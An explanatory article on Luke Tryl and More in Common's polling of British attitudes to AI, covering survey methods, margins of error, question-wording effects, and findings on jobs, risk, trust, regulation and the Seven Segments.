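# Luke Tryl on what British public opinion polling shows about AI

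## Luke Tryl, More in Common and how it measures opinion

Luke Tryl is the UK executive director of More in Common, a non-profit organisation that runs polls and focus groups on British public opinion about subjects including immigration, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). It publishes results as a think tank and also sells research to clients. Tryl has made few recorded statements about AI, so most of the evidence on the subject comes from More in Common's polls, and their reliability depends on how the organisation conducts them.

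### From education policy to polling

Tryl worked in education policy before he moved into polling. The government's biography of him, *Luke Tryl*, lists posts as an education researcher at Reform (a think tank, not the party Reform UK) and as head of education at the LGBT+ charity Stonewall. He was also special adviser to Nicky Morgan, the Conservative education secretary. Special advisers are temporary civil servants who give a minister political advice. After Morgan left the government in July 2016, he briefly directed the think tank Public Policy Projects, as Whittaker reported in *Ofsted strategy director Luke Tryl to lead New Schools Network*. From February 2017 to February 2019 he was director of corporate strategy at Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, where his duties included overseeing research.

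Tryl next became director of the New Schools Network, a charity that supports the state-funded schools known as free schools. Tes' *Luke Tryl leaves New Schools Network* (2019) reported that he was leaving after five months. He also appears on an undated staff list in *Telling Your Best Story*, published by Public First, a consultancy that runs polls and focus groups. The list doesn't give his job title or his dates there. At More in Common he has overseen the creation of an in-house UK research agency, according to the staff profile *Luke Tryl*, and he directs its regular polls and focus groups. He is therefore responsible for the research methods as well as for his commentary in the press.

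### A think tank with clients

More in Common began after a far-right extremist murdered the Labour MP Jo Cox in June 2016. Its name comes from Cox's first speech in Parliament, which More in Common's *About us* quotes: people "have far more in common than that which divides us". Tim Dixon, one of the founders, was a close friend of Cox, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Born of Political Violence, This Group Helps Nonprofit Causes Find ‘Surprising’ Allies* (2024). The organisation now has offices in seven countries.

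In Britain, More in Common publishes research on public opinion, advises paying clients on strategy and communications, and tries out local projects meant to bring people together. *Helping leaders better navigate public opinion*, its brochure for clients, gives the larger purpose of this work as a more united Britain. That aim is unusual for a pollster, and it gives the organisation a reason to look for agreement. Readers therefore have some cause to check the survey question behind any More in Common finding that Britons of all kinds think alike about AI.

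In 2025, More in Common's UK operation received income from 80 organisations, none of which supplied more than 10% of the total, according to its *Funding*. About two thirds came from consultancy projects for businesses, campaign groups, charities, local government and other non-profits, and the rest from institutional funders. More in Common promises to name the client whenever it publishes a commissioned poll. Partners may help develop the questions for its public reports, but More in Common has the final say over the design and text.

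AI companies are among these clients. More in Common's archive of results, *Polling Tables*, includes two surveys for Google DeepMind: one of workers in four countries in May and June 2026, and one of scientists in July and August. A separate set of questions from September 2026, titled "AI threat perception", lists no client. None of this is a reason to think the numbers are wrong. A client is more likely to influence which subjects and questions are chosen, and readers cannot tell from a table of results which questions were left out.

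### How a poll works

A single round of polling often covers several subjects. The AI threat questions ran from 11 to 15 September 2026, the same dates as questions about voting intention, sanctions over the West Bank, and hipsters. Some or all of the respondents may have answered every set of questions.

More in Common usually polls 2,000 to 3,000 adults online, all in Great Britain, so the results leave out Northern Ireland. Online pollsters generally draw respondents from panels of people who have signed up to take surveys, and they set quotas so that respondents roughly resemble the country. More in Common puts particular effort into reaching people without a university education.

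The quotas never come out exactly right, so More in Common then weights its results to match the adult population by age, gender, region, education, ethnicity and past vote. This weighting is what makes a poll "nationally representative". As an invented example using education alone, suppose graduates make up 35% of adults but 50% of a sample. Each graduate's answer then counts as 35/50, or 0.7, of a person's, and each non-graduate's as 65/50, or 1.3. If 60% of the graduates and 40% of the non-graduates say they trust AI, the raw figure is 50%, and the weighted figure is 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 40 = 47%.

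Even a perfectly drawn sample would differ a little from the population by chance, which statisticians call sampling error. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p at 50% and n at 2,000, that is √(0.25/2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 2.2 points either way. So if exactly half the country held some view of AI, about 95 in 100 such samples would give a figure between 48% and 52%.

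The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. More in Common also sorts respondents by their values into groups it calls the Seven Segments. If the segments were equal in size, each would have about 286 people in a sample of 2,000. The margin of error for a single segment would then be nearly 6 points, so a 5-point difference between two segments could easily be due to chance.

### Why the real error is larger

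The formula assumes that everyone in the population had a known chance of selection. Online panels don't meet this assumption because their members volunteer. Weighting can correct only the imbalances that the pollster knows about and can measure. This matters for polling on AI because people who take surveys on a screen may well be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, region, education and vote, and none of More in Common's listed weights would correct for that. Weighting by past vote is also imperfect, because some people misremember how they voted or whether they voted at all.

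Weighting also makes a poll less precise. When some answers count for more than others, the poll behaves like a smaller one. In the invented example above, the weights of 0.7 and 1.3 reduce 2,000 interviews to the equivalent of about 1,835, which widens the margin of error from 2.2 points to 2.3. Weighting on six traits at once usually reduces precision further.

Elections make it possible to measure a poll's total error. The British Polling Council, an association of firms that publish polls, compared the final polls at every general election since 2001 with the results. It found that 90% of the estimates of a party's vote share fell within 4 points of the result, and two thirds within 2 points. If chance were the only source of error, 90% of estimates from a sample of 2,000 would fall within about 1.8 points, so the actual errors have been around twice as large as chance alone would produce.

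The two standards are easy to mix up. In a May 2025 post, Tryl reported a poll of 2,212 people with Reform UK on 27% and Labour on 23%, and called it his organisation's first Reform lead "outside the margin of error". That is right if chance is the only source of error, since the 95% margin on a gap like that is about 3 points. Judging by the Council's record, though, either party's share could have been 4 points out.

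Polls on AI cannot be checked against an election result. More in Common describes itself as among the most accurate pollsters of the 2024 general election, and a good result there is some evidence that its samples are sound, but it does not show whether a question about regulating AI captured what people think. The 4-point figure comes from voting polls and cannot simply be applied to opinions on AI, for which the true error is unknown.

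### What the published tables allow a reader to check

More in Common belongs to the British Polling Council and publishes its tables under the Council's rules. The Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires a member that reports a poll to name the client, the dates, the method, the sample size and the population the sample represents. Within two working days, the member must also post, or supply on request, the exact questions in the order people saw them and the weighted and unweighted numbers behind each result.

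Clients may keep a poll's results private, but once a client releases some of them, the pollster must also release any other findings that cast doubt on the published part. This protects readers when a client quotes one flattering answer out of five, but not when a client dislikes all the results and publishes none of them.

The British Polling Council does not judge quality. It has no power over question wording or sampling, and in *Making A Complaint* it forbids members to present their membership as a quality accreditation. More in Common calls itself an "accredited member" in its brochure, which is best taken only as a promise of disclosure.

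### What focus groups add

A focus group is a guided discussion among a few recruited people. More in Common runs them online and in person, and Tryl chairs many himself. When Public Finance interviewed him for *Poll Positions* (2026), he had run one the night before and had another to chair later that day.

The interview also illustrates how polls and focus groups work together. More in Common's 2025 report *Shattered Britain* found that seven in ten Britons thought the country was on the wrong track, but that figure doesn't show what people had in mind. In focus groups, Tryl said, people describe the years since the 2008 recession as "one thing after another", and they tell his team that they can no longer afford day trips with their children or social care for elderly parents. Pollsters learn from this which experiences lie behind the figure and which words people use for them, so they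 can write better questions for the next poll.

A focus group cannot measure how common a view is. If six of eight participants fear for their jobs because of AI, that is very weak evidence of how many people in the country do. The recruiter chose the participants, one confident speaker can sway the others, and people may soften views they expect the group to dislike. Whoever writes up the session then chooses which remarks to quote. When Tryl says he hears a remark "all the time", that is a reason to test it in a poll.

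### How a question can move the answer

People with a settled opinion give much the same answer however a pollster phrases the question, but people without one have to make up an answer on the spot, so they rely on the question's wording. Even people who use a chatbot every day still lack settled opinions on much about AI, because few of them have had reason to decide how a government should license the companies that build it.

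Agree/disagree questions often skew results because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. If pollsters ask one sample whether "AI will do more harm than good" and another whether "AI will do more good than harm", the two shares who agree can add up to more than 100%. Asking people to choose between the two views avoids acquiescence. But if the question doesn't offer "don't know", people who have no view must still pick a side, and the poll will record opinions that hardly exist.

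If a poll lists eight possible dangers of AI and asks people to tick the ones that worry them, they may tick a danger they had never thought about, and they cannot tick one that isn't listed. An open question such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" usually produces lower figures for each danger, but those figures better reflect what people were already worried about. Neither format measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they judge politics, because a voter can name job losses as a worry in a survey about AI without considering AI when voting.

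Pollsters can measure the effect of wording by giving each version of a question to a random half of the sample. With 1,000 people in each half, the two results must differ by more than about 4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. More in Common also sells two techniques that don't use agreement scales. In MaxDiff, people see a few items at a time and choose the most and least important. In a conjoint survey, they choose between whole packages, such as a strict AI law with slower growth or a loose one with faster growth. Both techniques force people to make trade-offs, but only among the options the designer includes.

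### Tryl's case for polling

Tryl told Public Finance that he is frustrated to hear that the public will not engage with trade-offs, "when they will", and he blamed politicians for failing to level with people. He also disputed the common criticism that polls and focus groups encourage short-term thinking. He thinks they do the opposite, because those who get ahead of public opinion "can understand where you can build bigger coalitions for change". He gave the example of climate change, which he thinks a country can tackle only by bringing the public along.

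By contrast, he said, the government's decision to limit the winter fuel allowance, a payment to pensioners, "came out of nowhere", with no groundwork laid, and ministers later retreated. This is a fair example of what happens when a government surprises people with a choice, but it is weaker as a defence of polling, because a minister who had seen bad numbers in advance might just as well have dropped the idea as argued for it. The climate example explains why a coalition is necessary but doesn't show that a poll ever built one. Tryl also runs an organisation funded largely by selling this kind of research, so he is not a neutral judge of its uses.

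In the same interview, Tryl mentioned AI as a change on which people should have a say sooner. But polling early means measuring opinion before it has settled, when changes in wording affect the answers most. A single early percentage for or against an AI policy therefore deserves much less confidence than its 2-point margin of error suggests. An early poll can still help politicians find out which arguments people respond to, especially if it tries several wordings and focus groups come first.

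## What the polls find on jobs, danger and regulation

More in Common's *Britons’ attitudes towards technology* shows that people in Britain generally like the technology they already use but are much less sure about AI. More in Common lists the report in *The New Britain Project* as part of its work with the think tank of that name. The online version doesn't give the polling dates or the sample size, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. It uses the Seven Segments, which More in Common published in July 2025, and mentions a recent backlash over the Online Safety Act, so it is later than that.

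### Welcome in daily life

In the report, 65% of Britons think technology has improved the way they shop, 61% the way they get their news, and 60% the way they deal with bills and banking. They are less sure about its effect on social and community life, though 41% see a positive impact and only 11% a negative one. Most people use technology to send money or book tickets, and half use it to book a GP appointment or pay council tax.

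All of these questions concern tools whose effects people have already felt. The answers are a poor guide to views of AI, which are much less favourable when pollsters ask about it by name. In April 2026 the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over across the UK for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). In that survey, 28% agreed that AI is positive for the UK and 27% that it will improve their own life, while 48% said they would rather avoid technologies based on it. Even so, 43% expected to use AI in the future and 26% did not.

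A majority of people polled for the More in Common report also say technological change is happening a little or much too fast. Someone can be glad of every change so far, including online shopping, and still want the next one to come more slowly, so this answer is poor evidence that people want to stop AI altogether.

The most hopeful figure comes from a poll of 4,050 people that More in Common ran in November 2025 for Wellcome, a charitable foundation that funds scientific research. Asked what made them hopeful about the future, people most often named medical advances (31%), technology (30%) and scientific innovation (26%), according to Wellcome's *Science a source of hope when Britons have an otherwise bleak view*. Tryl called science "a rare exception to the nation's sense of gloom". But most people did not name technology, and those who did may have been thinking of cancer scanners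 or electric cars rather than AI. The margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the poll also cannot show whether medical advances or technology came first.

### Help for professionals, but no final say

More in Common found that people are positive about AI when it supports a professional, for instance by helping a doctor make a diagnosis or the military identify targets. They object when AI makes significant decisions about people or replaces the professional entirely. For example, they reject AI as the only point of contact for medical advice and AI that decides whether a drone should use lethal force.

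Other surveys support this. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults in December 2025, only 8% said they would trust AI with every task. In a survey by the research organisation NatCen in October and November 2024, many people wanted humans to remain accountable for decisions made with AI, especially in justice and welfare. This result is particularly useful because NatCen draws its panel from random samples and interviews some people by telephone, which avoids much of the problem with volunteer online panels.

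However, the preference for a human depends on the condition that human is in. In a separate King's College London study of AI in healthcare, 78% said they would trust a doctor more than AI for psychological therapy, and 5% said the reverse. Trust in the doctor's judgment fell when the researchers described the doctor as nearing the end of a long and busy shift. People may care less about having a human make the decision than about having someone competent who is paying attention.

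Helping is also harder to distinguish from deciding in practice than in a survey question. If software picks the targets and an officer approves each one in a few seconds, the officer formally makes the decision, but the software has largely determined it. People who accept AI that "identifies targets" might well object to that arrangement, and the published findings don't show how much human involvement they would consider enough.

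### Whom people trust with AI

More in Common found that people most trust the NHS, scientists, schools and universities to serve their interests when introducing new technology. They are more sceptical about leaving control to the government, large technology companies and social media platforms. The scepticism about technology companies is consistent with YouGov polling from autumn 2026, in which three in five Britons said they were not fans of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*).

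More in Common suggests that people trust public services because they see technology at work there, in doctors' appointments and children's homework. That is plausible, but people may just have been saying that they like the NHS. The NHS also answers to ministers and buys much of its software from private companies, so an AI tool in a hospital could involve the NHS, the government and a private company. The high trust in the NHS might fall after a news story about which company supplied the tool.

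A third of Britons think employers should have the most say over how new technologies are introduced at work, and another quarter think workers and trade unions should. The first figure doesn't necessarily show confidence in employers. In the King's College London survey, 59% expected companies to spend what they save through AI on more AI, leading to further job losses, and only 15% expected them to hire people in new roles. Asked who would gain economically from AI, 65% said mainly wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% said the benefits would be shared fairly.

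### Tryl on white-collar jobs

Tryl told Public Finance that AI looks set to affect white-collar jobs most, "at least initially". He was talking about young graduates in cities who had worked hard but couldn't get the graduate-level jobs they expected. He said disillusionment used to be mainly blue-collar but has now spread to this group, and that AI would add "a very interesting and different style of displacement".

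The King's College London survey suggests that the public shares his expectations about the labour market, though a poll can't show whether he is right. Asked which workers were most at risk from AI, 38% chose junior and entry-level workers in professional roles and 28% chose middle managers and experienced professionals. Only 22% chose routine manual workers such as factory staff and delivery drivers, and 5% chose skilled manual workers such as plumbers. Almost half (46%) thought AI would replace computer programmers or reduce their number, and 44% said the same of graphic designers.

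Workers' fears for their own jobs show a similar pattern. Among graduates, 45% were worried about AI replacing their job, compared with 34% of non-graduates. The survey included 740 graduate workers and 457 non-graduates, so the margin of error on the gap is about 6 points, and chance is unlikely to explain an 11-point gap. Graduates were also more excited about AI making their job easier or more interesting, by 41% to 28%. They are probably both more worried and more excited because AI can already do some of their work. But the comparison is only a rough test of Tryl's remark, because it groups workers by education and many people without a degree work in offices.

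### Fear for the economy and fear for one's own job

In the same survey, 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, but only 38% were worried about losing their own job to it, and 55% were not. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports a similar figure for 2026, when one in three adults thought AI could put their job at risk.

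The two answers can both be reasonable. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would be right to think their own job was safe, but all of them would have reason to worry about the effect on wages, taxes and their children's prospects. Half of parents with children under 30 were worried about how AI would affect their child's career. Some workers may also be too optimistic about their own jobs, as people often are about personal risks. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

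Opinium also interviewed 506 senior decision-makers in UK businesses with more than ten employees. They answered the third and fifth questions in the table, which were about their own organisations.

| King's College London, April 2026 | Public | Workers | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI | 69% | 69% | 63% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57% | 54% | 37% |
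| In five years, AI will mainly be replacing workers | 47% | 44% | 23% |
| Companies will invest savings from AI in more AI, not in new roles | 59% | 58% | 51% |
| Worried about AI replacing their own job (for employers, jobs in their organisation) | not reported | 38% | 45% |

Like workers, employers are less worried about replacement at their own firm than the public is about jobs in general. Their answers deserve some weight because they will make many of the decisions, but managers have an obvious reason not to tell a pollster that redundancies are coming.

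### How firm the job figures are

Some of the most quotable results from the King's College London survey are weaker than they look. Its press release, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), reports that half the public think the impact of AI will be "worse than a normal recession", but the question asked what would follow if AI led to widespread job losses. Someone who considers such losses very unlikely could still give that answer.

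The release also reports that nearly six in ten agree with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years. The question described this outcome without mentioning Amodei and asked how likely it was, and 56% said very or fairly likely. When the researchers instead asked people to choose from a range of percentages, only 15% expected AI to replace more than half of entry-level roles within three years. The shorter period explains some of the difference, and the second question covered all entry-level roles, not just office jobs. But the first question also gave people the figure of one half instead of letting them choose one.

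A similar problem affects the finding that 57% think AI will eliminate "far more jobs than it creates". Another 17% chose the alternative, that AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. People who expected a modest net loss had no option that matched their view. On a separate agree/disagree question, 28% agreed that new jobs would make up for the lost ones. Pessimists outnumber optimists on both questions, and this is more reliable than the size of their lead, which depends on the question format.

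An Ipsos poll for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, also found that more people saw AI as a risk to the economy (39%) than as an opportunity (20%) (*Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk*, 2025). Among people who had never used AI, 56% saw a risk, compared with 26% of weekly users. Use and optimism do go together, as the institute says, but this doesn't show that using AI makes people optimistic, since people who expect to like a technology are also the first to try it.

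Google DeepMind, which develops AI, paid for More in Common's two 2026 surveys of workers and scientists. The British figures from the workers' survey are a better guide to opinion in Britain than the average across all four countries, which could hide large differences. Scientists are also not representative of the public. In a poll of 142 scientists for the Wellcome research, 65% belonged to More in Common's two most left-leaning segments, about twice the share in the population.

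### How dangerous people think AI is

In December 2025, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. That wording is mild because it specifies no date or probability, and most of the 75% were only "somewhat" concerned. The 29% who were "very concerned" are a better guide to how many people are seriously worried. In the King's College London survey, 41% agreed with the more personal statement that they were afraid of AI.

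YouGov asked a blunter question on 10 September 2026, in *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human…* (2026). People had to say whether this was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. Someone who puts the chance at 50% might answer "realistic", but so might someone who puts it at 2% and thinks that is far too high, so the answers don't give a public estimate of the risk. Comparing them with the 75% from December wouldn't show a trend either, because the questions differ.

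Worry about AI rose in 2026. In September, YouGov reported growing concern in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, after a week of public warnings about the technology's risks. Ipsos (2026) found British anxiety about technology in general at record levels. More in Common's "AI threat perception" poll began on 11 September, the day after YouGov's question about human extinction. If the warnings raised people's fears, they probably affected that poll to some extent too, and repeating it in a quieter month would show how much of the effect lasted. More in Common had also polled in January 2026 about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. More in Common's archive lists both polls by title and date, without commentary on the results.

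Over a longer period the change looks smaller. A second King's College London report, based on a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026, found that 52% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023. The share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. If the earlier sample was about the same size, shifts of 4 points are only just larger than chance would usually produce. That is a small change over nearly three years in which AI improved greatly and many people began to use it.

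The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked adults in Great Britain about risks and benefits in the same month and got a very different result. Only 38% saw more risks than benefits, 13% saw more benefits, and 43% thought the two were equal. In the Deltapoll survey, just 14% took neither side. The most likely reason for the difference is that the ONS offered "equal" as an answer. A politician could truthfully quote either survey, but the ONS figures suggest that a large part of the public has mixed feelings and sides with the pessimists only when pushed to choose.

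Concern about AI also competes with more immediate problems. When the ONS asked about the important issues facing the country, people most often named the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%). Unlike YouGov's 75%, these figures measure salience, and they give no sign that fear of AI rivals those worries. Worry about the economy may, however, include worry about what AI will do to jobs.

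### Regulation and safety testing

More in Common's archive lists no AI poll from October or November 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The government had its own evidence that year from a Deltapoll survey in nine countries. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies, published a survey on attitudes to AI, and YouGov polled for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Both surveys found strong support for regulation. ControlAI wanted that result and chose the questions, so the institutes' survey is better evidence of that support.

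*Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) reports that King's College London research from April 2026 also found strong support for tighter regulation and government-backed retraining. People may want rules partly because they expect greater use of AI to make companies' decisions less transparent and accountable. In the research, 52% of the public agreed that it would, and 22% disagreed. Among employers, who are more positive about AI on most questions, 60% agreed.

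Support falls when pollsters ask about a specific measure that somebody would have to pay for. YouGov found that 47% of Britons would support a tax on AI, 20% would oppose it, and a third had no view either way. Questions about safety testing rarely mention a cost. Almost anyone will agree that a company should test a powerful system before selling it, but far fewer people have thought about how long a test should take, or whether Britain should refuse a product that is already on sale in the United States.

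In the More in Common technology report, voters of every party rank protecting children from harm online as their top priority. Stopping new forms of fraud, making the NHS more efficient, creating jobs and preventing job losses from automation also rank highly, well ahead of developing "world-leading AI". People think the government has made too little progress on the NHS and on protecting jobs.

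The same people are reluctant to leave control of technology to the government, which would have to write and enforce most of the rules they want. They may prefer to have scientists or an independent regulator in charge. Or they may distrust the government but still prefer its rules to none. Pollsters could find out by asking people to choose between specific bodies, such as a government department, an independent regulator and the companies themselves, and telling them what powers each would have.

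## How attitudes to AI differ between groups and places

The national figures on AI combine the answers of people whose trust in governments and companies varies widely. More in Common explains these differences mainly through its Seven Segments, which group the British public by values. *Shattered Britain* (2025), a More in Common report with Tryl as first author, introduced the segments.

### How More in Common builds the segments

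The segments come from a poll of 13,464 adults in Great Britain in March and April 2025. The questions covered economics, trust in institutions, conspiracy theories, free speech, multiculturalism and how children should be brought up. Psychologists use the last of these as an indirect measure of how much someone values obedience. More in Common's *The Seven Segments of Britain* says people divide over choices such as whether the country's problems have simple fixes and whether to preserve its political institutions or "burn them all down". None of the listed inputs concerns AI, and More in Common did not use demographic traits such as age and income to define the segments.

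Two statistical steps sort respondents into groups based on their answers. Answers to related questions tend to rise and fall together, so principal component analysis first combines them into a smaller number of scores. K-means clustering then places a chosen number of centre points among the respondents. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

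Suppose people were scored from 0 to 10 on only two things, trust in institutions and appetite for radical change. One group's centre is at 3 for trust and 7 for change, and another's is at 8 and 3. Someone who scores 2 and 8 is 1.4 points from the first centre and 7.8 from the second, so they clearly belong in the first group. Someone who scores 5 and 5 also goes into the first group, but less clearly, because they are 2.8 points from its centre and 3.6 from the other.

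The groups depend on which questions the researchers ask and how many groups they choose to have. More in Common used a different set of seven in 2020. For the 2025 version it added questions on radical change and conspiracy thinking, and one result was the Dissenting Disruptors, a group that resembles the earlier groups less than the other new ones do.

| Segment | Share of the public | General outlook |
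|---|---|---|
| Progressive Activists | 12% | Politically engaged, motivated by social justice, reluctant to compromise |
| Incrementalist Left | 21% | Left of centre, trust experts, prefer gradual reform and avoid political arguments |
| Established Liberals | 9% | Prosperous and confident that the system broadly works |
| Sceptical Scrollers | 10% | Have lost faith in institutions and look online for the truth |
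| Rooted Patriots | 20% | Feel overlooked by elites but don't want to overthrow the system |
| Traditional Conservatives | 8% | Respect authority and tradition, believe in individual responsibility |
| Dissenting Disruptors | 20% | Distrust institutions and want radical change under strong leaders |

These groups don't match parties or classes. Progressive Activists make up 47% of Green supporters, but many Progressive Activists vote Labour or, in Scotland, for the SNP. Many have well-paid graduate jobs, yet they are among the most likely to say they are struggling financially, partly because so many rent and have student debt. The groups do differ in age, though. Among Sceptical Scrollers, 46% are under 35, while 30% of Traditional Conservatives are over 75, so age may partly explain any difference between these two groups' views on AI.

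### What each segment thinks about technology

Established Liberals are the keenest on AI. More in Common's technology report describes them as using AI at home and at work, wanting technology to spread as fast as possible, and being happy for either public services or private companies to have more of it. They are also the segment closest to the government's plans for technology and growth. The Incrementalist Left are confident users too, and among the more enthusiastic about expanding new technology. They feel its benefits in ordinary tasks such as shopping online and dealing with tax or passports.

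Progressive Activists are much less likely than the other liberal segments to use AI regularly for everyday tasks, although only Established Liberals are more likely to call themselves "tech savvy". They have little trust in how government and big business use technology, a view they share with Rooted Patriots, Traditional Conservatives and Dissenting Disruptors, with whom they disagree about much else. Lessons in how to use AI would probably not win them over, because they already feel at ease with technology and distrust the organisations that control it.

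Dissenting Disruptors distrust almost everyone who might introduce new technology, including the government, companies and all public services. They are particularly sceptical about child safety and lean towards preventing harm even if that slows progress. Rooted Patriots have few strong feelings about technology. They want it to make life easier and are the most likely to name saving money as a benefit. Sceptical Scrollers spend more time online than most people but are the most likely to say technology often makes them feel lonely or isolated.

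The four segments that More in Common describes as having low trust in how government and big business use technology make up 60% of the public (12 + 20 + 8 + 20). The share of Britons who are distrustful could be above or below half, because "low trust" describes a segment's general tendency rather than every member's view, and More in Common gives no percentages with its descriptions. For example, if 55% of people in those four segments and 30% of people in the other three were distrustful, the national figure would be 45% (0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 30).

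Traditional Conservatives are one of the four low-trust segments, yet they are the most likely to trust large companies with new technology rather than the government or public services. Both findings could be right if the second comes from a question that made people choose between companies and the state. Someone who distrusts both might still prefer a company, while Established Liberals, who trust both, would have less reason to favour companies. The result could also be due to chance, because Traditional Conservatives are the smallest segment and their results have the widest margin of error.

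Which segments have low trust also depends on the subject. When More in Common studied attitudes to science for Wellcome, the least trusting groups were Dissenting Disruptors, Sceptical Scrollers and Rooted Patriots. Tryl and his co-authors found high trust in experts among Progressive Activists and Traditional Conservatives. People in these two segments may well trust scientists but distrust the ministers and companies that put science to use.

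### Four types of constituency

More in Common also sorts parliamentary constituencies into four types, using two questions: whether technology does more good than harm, and whether it should spread further.

| | Want technology to spread further | Hesitant or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Think it does more good than harm** | Hopeful futurists: Battersea, Birmingham Ladywood, Cambridge | Wait-and-see-ers: Ely and East Cambridgeshire, North Cotswolds, East Surrey |
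| **Doubt that it does** | Qualified optimists: Barrow and Furness, Bolton West, Halifax | Tech-wary: Merthyr Tydfil, North East Fife, Clacton |

The bottom row covers both qualified optimists, who are unsure of technology's benefits, and the tech-wary, who think it does more harm than good. People in a town short of good jobs might want more investment in technology even before they know whether it will help them.

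People in cities, especially London, are more optimistic about technology, according to More in Common, while people in rural and post-industrial areas, and in most of Wales and Scotland, are more sceptical. But Barrow, Bolton and Halifax lean towards spreading technology despite their long industrial histories. Party loyalty doesn't explain these differences either, since three tech-wary constituencies elected a Labour, a Liberal Democrat and a Reform UK MP at the 2024 general election.

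An ordinary poll can't measure opinion in a single constituency. Great Britain has 632 of them, so a sample of 2,000 includes about three people in each. Pollsters usually use multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) instead. This method estimates how opinion varies with traits such as age, education and region, then applies those estimates to the known population of each seat. More in Common used MRP to map where the segments live and probably did something similar here. If so, the label for Halifax mostly reflects what people like its residents tend to think, and could miss a local reason for liking or disliking technology.

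### How much left and right explain

More in Common argues that left and right are no longer enough to explain public opinion. In *BSA 42*, the latest of NatCen's British Social Attitudes reports, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) tested how much left and right explain about attitudes to AI. They used the survey that NatCen ran for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, and scored respondents on a left-right scale and a libertarian-authoritarian scale. They compared the third of respondents at each end of each scale, nearly 1,100 people in each group.

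People on the left and right had similar views on regulation. Laws and regulations would make 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right more comfortable with AI, and approval by a government regulator would reassure 58% and 55% respectively. The researchers slightly exaggerate when they describe support as "equally high" in their summary. The margin of error on the 6-point gap is just under 4 points, so there is probably a small difference. The question also measured support for regulation imperfectly, because people who were already comfortable with AI, or whom no law would reassure, had little reason to choose either option.

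Income and digital skills mattered more than politics. Sippy and colleagues found that, after allowing for other traits, the odds of choosing laws and regulations were about 1.7 times as high among people with basic digital skills as among those without. A household income above £1,500 a month had about the same effect. If 60% of a group would otherwise choose laws and regulations, odds 1.7 times as high would raise the share to about 72%.

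Politics made more difference to views of particular uses of AI. The researchers subtracted each person's concern from the benefit they saw to get a score between −3 and +3. For AI that decides welfare eligibility, the average was −0.6 on the left and +0.2 on the right. For facial recognition in policing, it was +0.7 among libertarians and +1.6 among authoritarians. For AI that assesses cancer risk from scans, the averages were almost the same, at +1.3 on the left and +1.4 on the right. The Seven Segments draw on similar scales, so they too would probably divide more over policing and welfare than over cancer scans.

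Even so, the two political scales, together with ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, explained only 16% of the variation in views of police facial recognition and 1% for mental health chatbots. People with similar backgrounds and politics therefore often disagree about AI. Trust in institutions, which was not in this analysis but is one of the inputs to the Seven Segments, might explain some of the remaining variation.

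More in Common found that Labour voters trust the organisations that introduce new technology more, while Reform supporters trust all of them less, especially universities, the EU and the communications regulator Ofcom. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reported that Labour supporters were the heaviest users of AI assistants. But 82% of under-35s had used one, compared with 66% of all voters, and Labour does best among the young, so age may explain much of the difference between parties.

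### Sorting people by their views of AI

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), published by the research organisation Diffusion, groups people by what they think of AI itself. It uses a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults from November and December 2025. Stone used latent class analysis, which finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers. The questions covered how worried or excited people were, whether AI was moving too fast, whom they trusted and who they thought would gain. The online version, *UK Compass*, lists six "mindsets".

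| Mindset | Share of the public | Have used AI | Concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 81% | 27% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 83% | 46% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 82% | 81% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 44% | 62% |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 52% | 97% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 31% | 83% |

The first three groups are about equally likely to have used AI, but their concern ranges from 27% to 81%, so using AI doesn't reassure everyone. Diffusion also argues that many people worry because they understand AI, but its evidence for this is weaker because its index of "AI literacy" relies on people's ratings of their own familiarity with AI.

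Pragmatic Sceptics resemble Progressive Activists. They are highly educated, only 10% of them trust the government to control AI, and 40% intend to vote Green. Alarmed Populists don't resemble any single one of the Seven Segments. Similar shares of them support the Greens (28%) and Reform (25%), so they probably include both Progressive Activists and Dissenting Disruptors. Grouping people by their views of AI can combine people whom a segmentation by values would separate, because they fear AI equally but agree on little else.

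Diffusion says that the mindsets predict policy views, voting and responses to political messages better than any single demographic trait. This is a weak test, because each mindset combines answers to many questions. A fairer test would compare the mindsets with age, sex, education, income and place combined. The result is also partly circular, since almost all Alarmed Populists are concerned about AI because that concern is part of how the group is defined.

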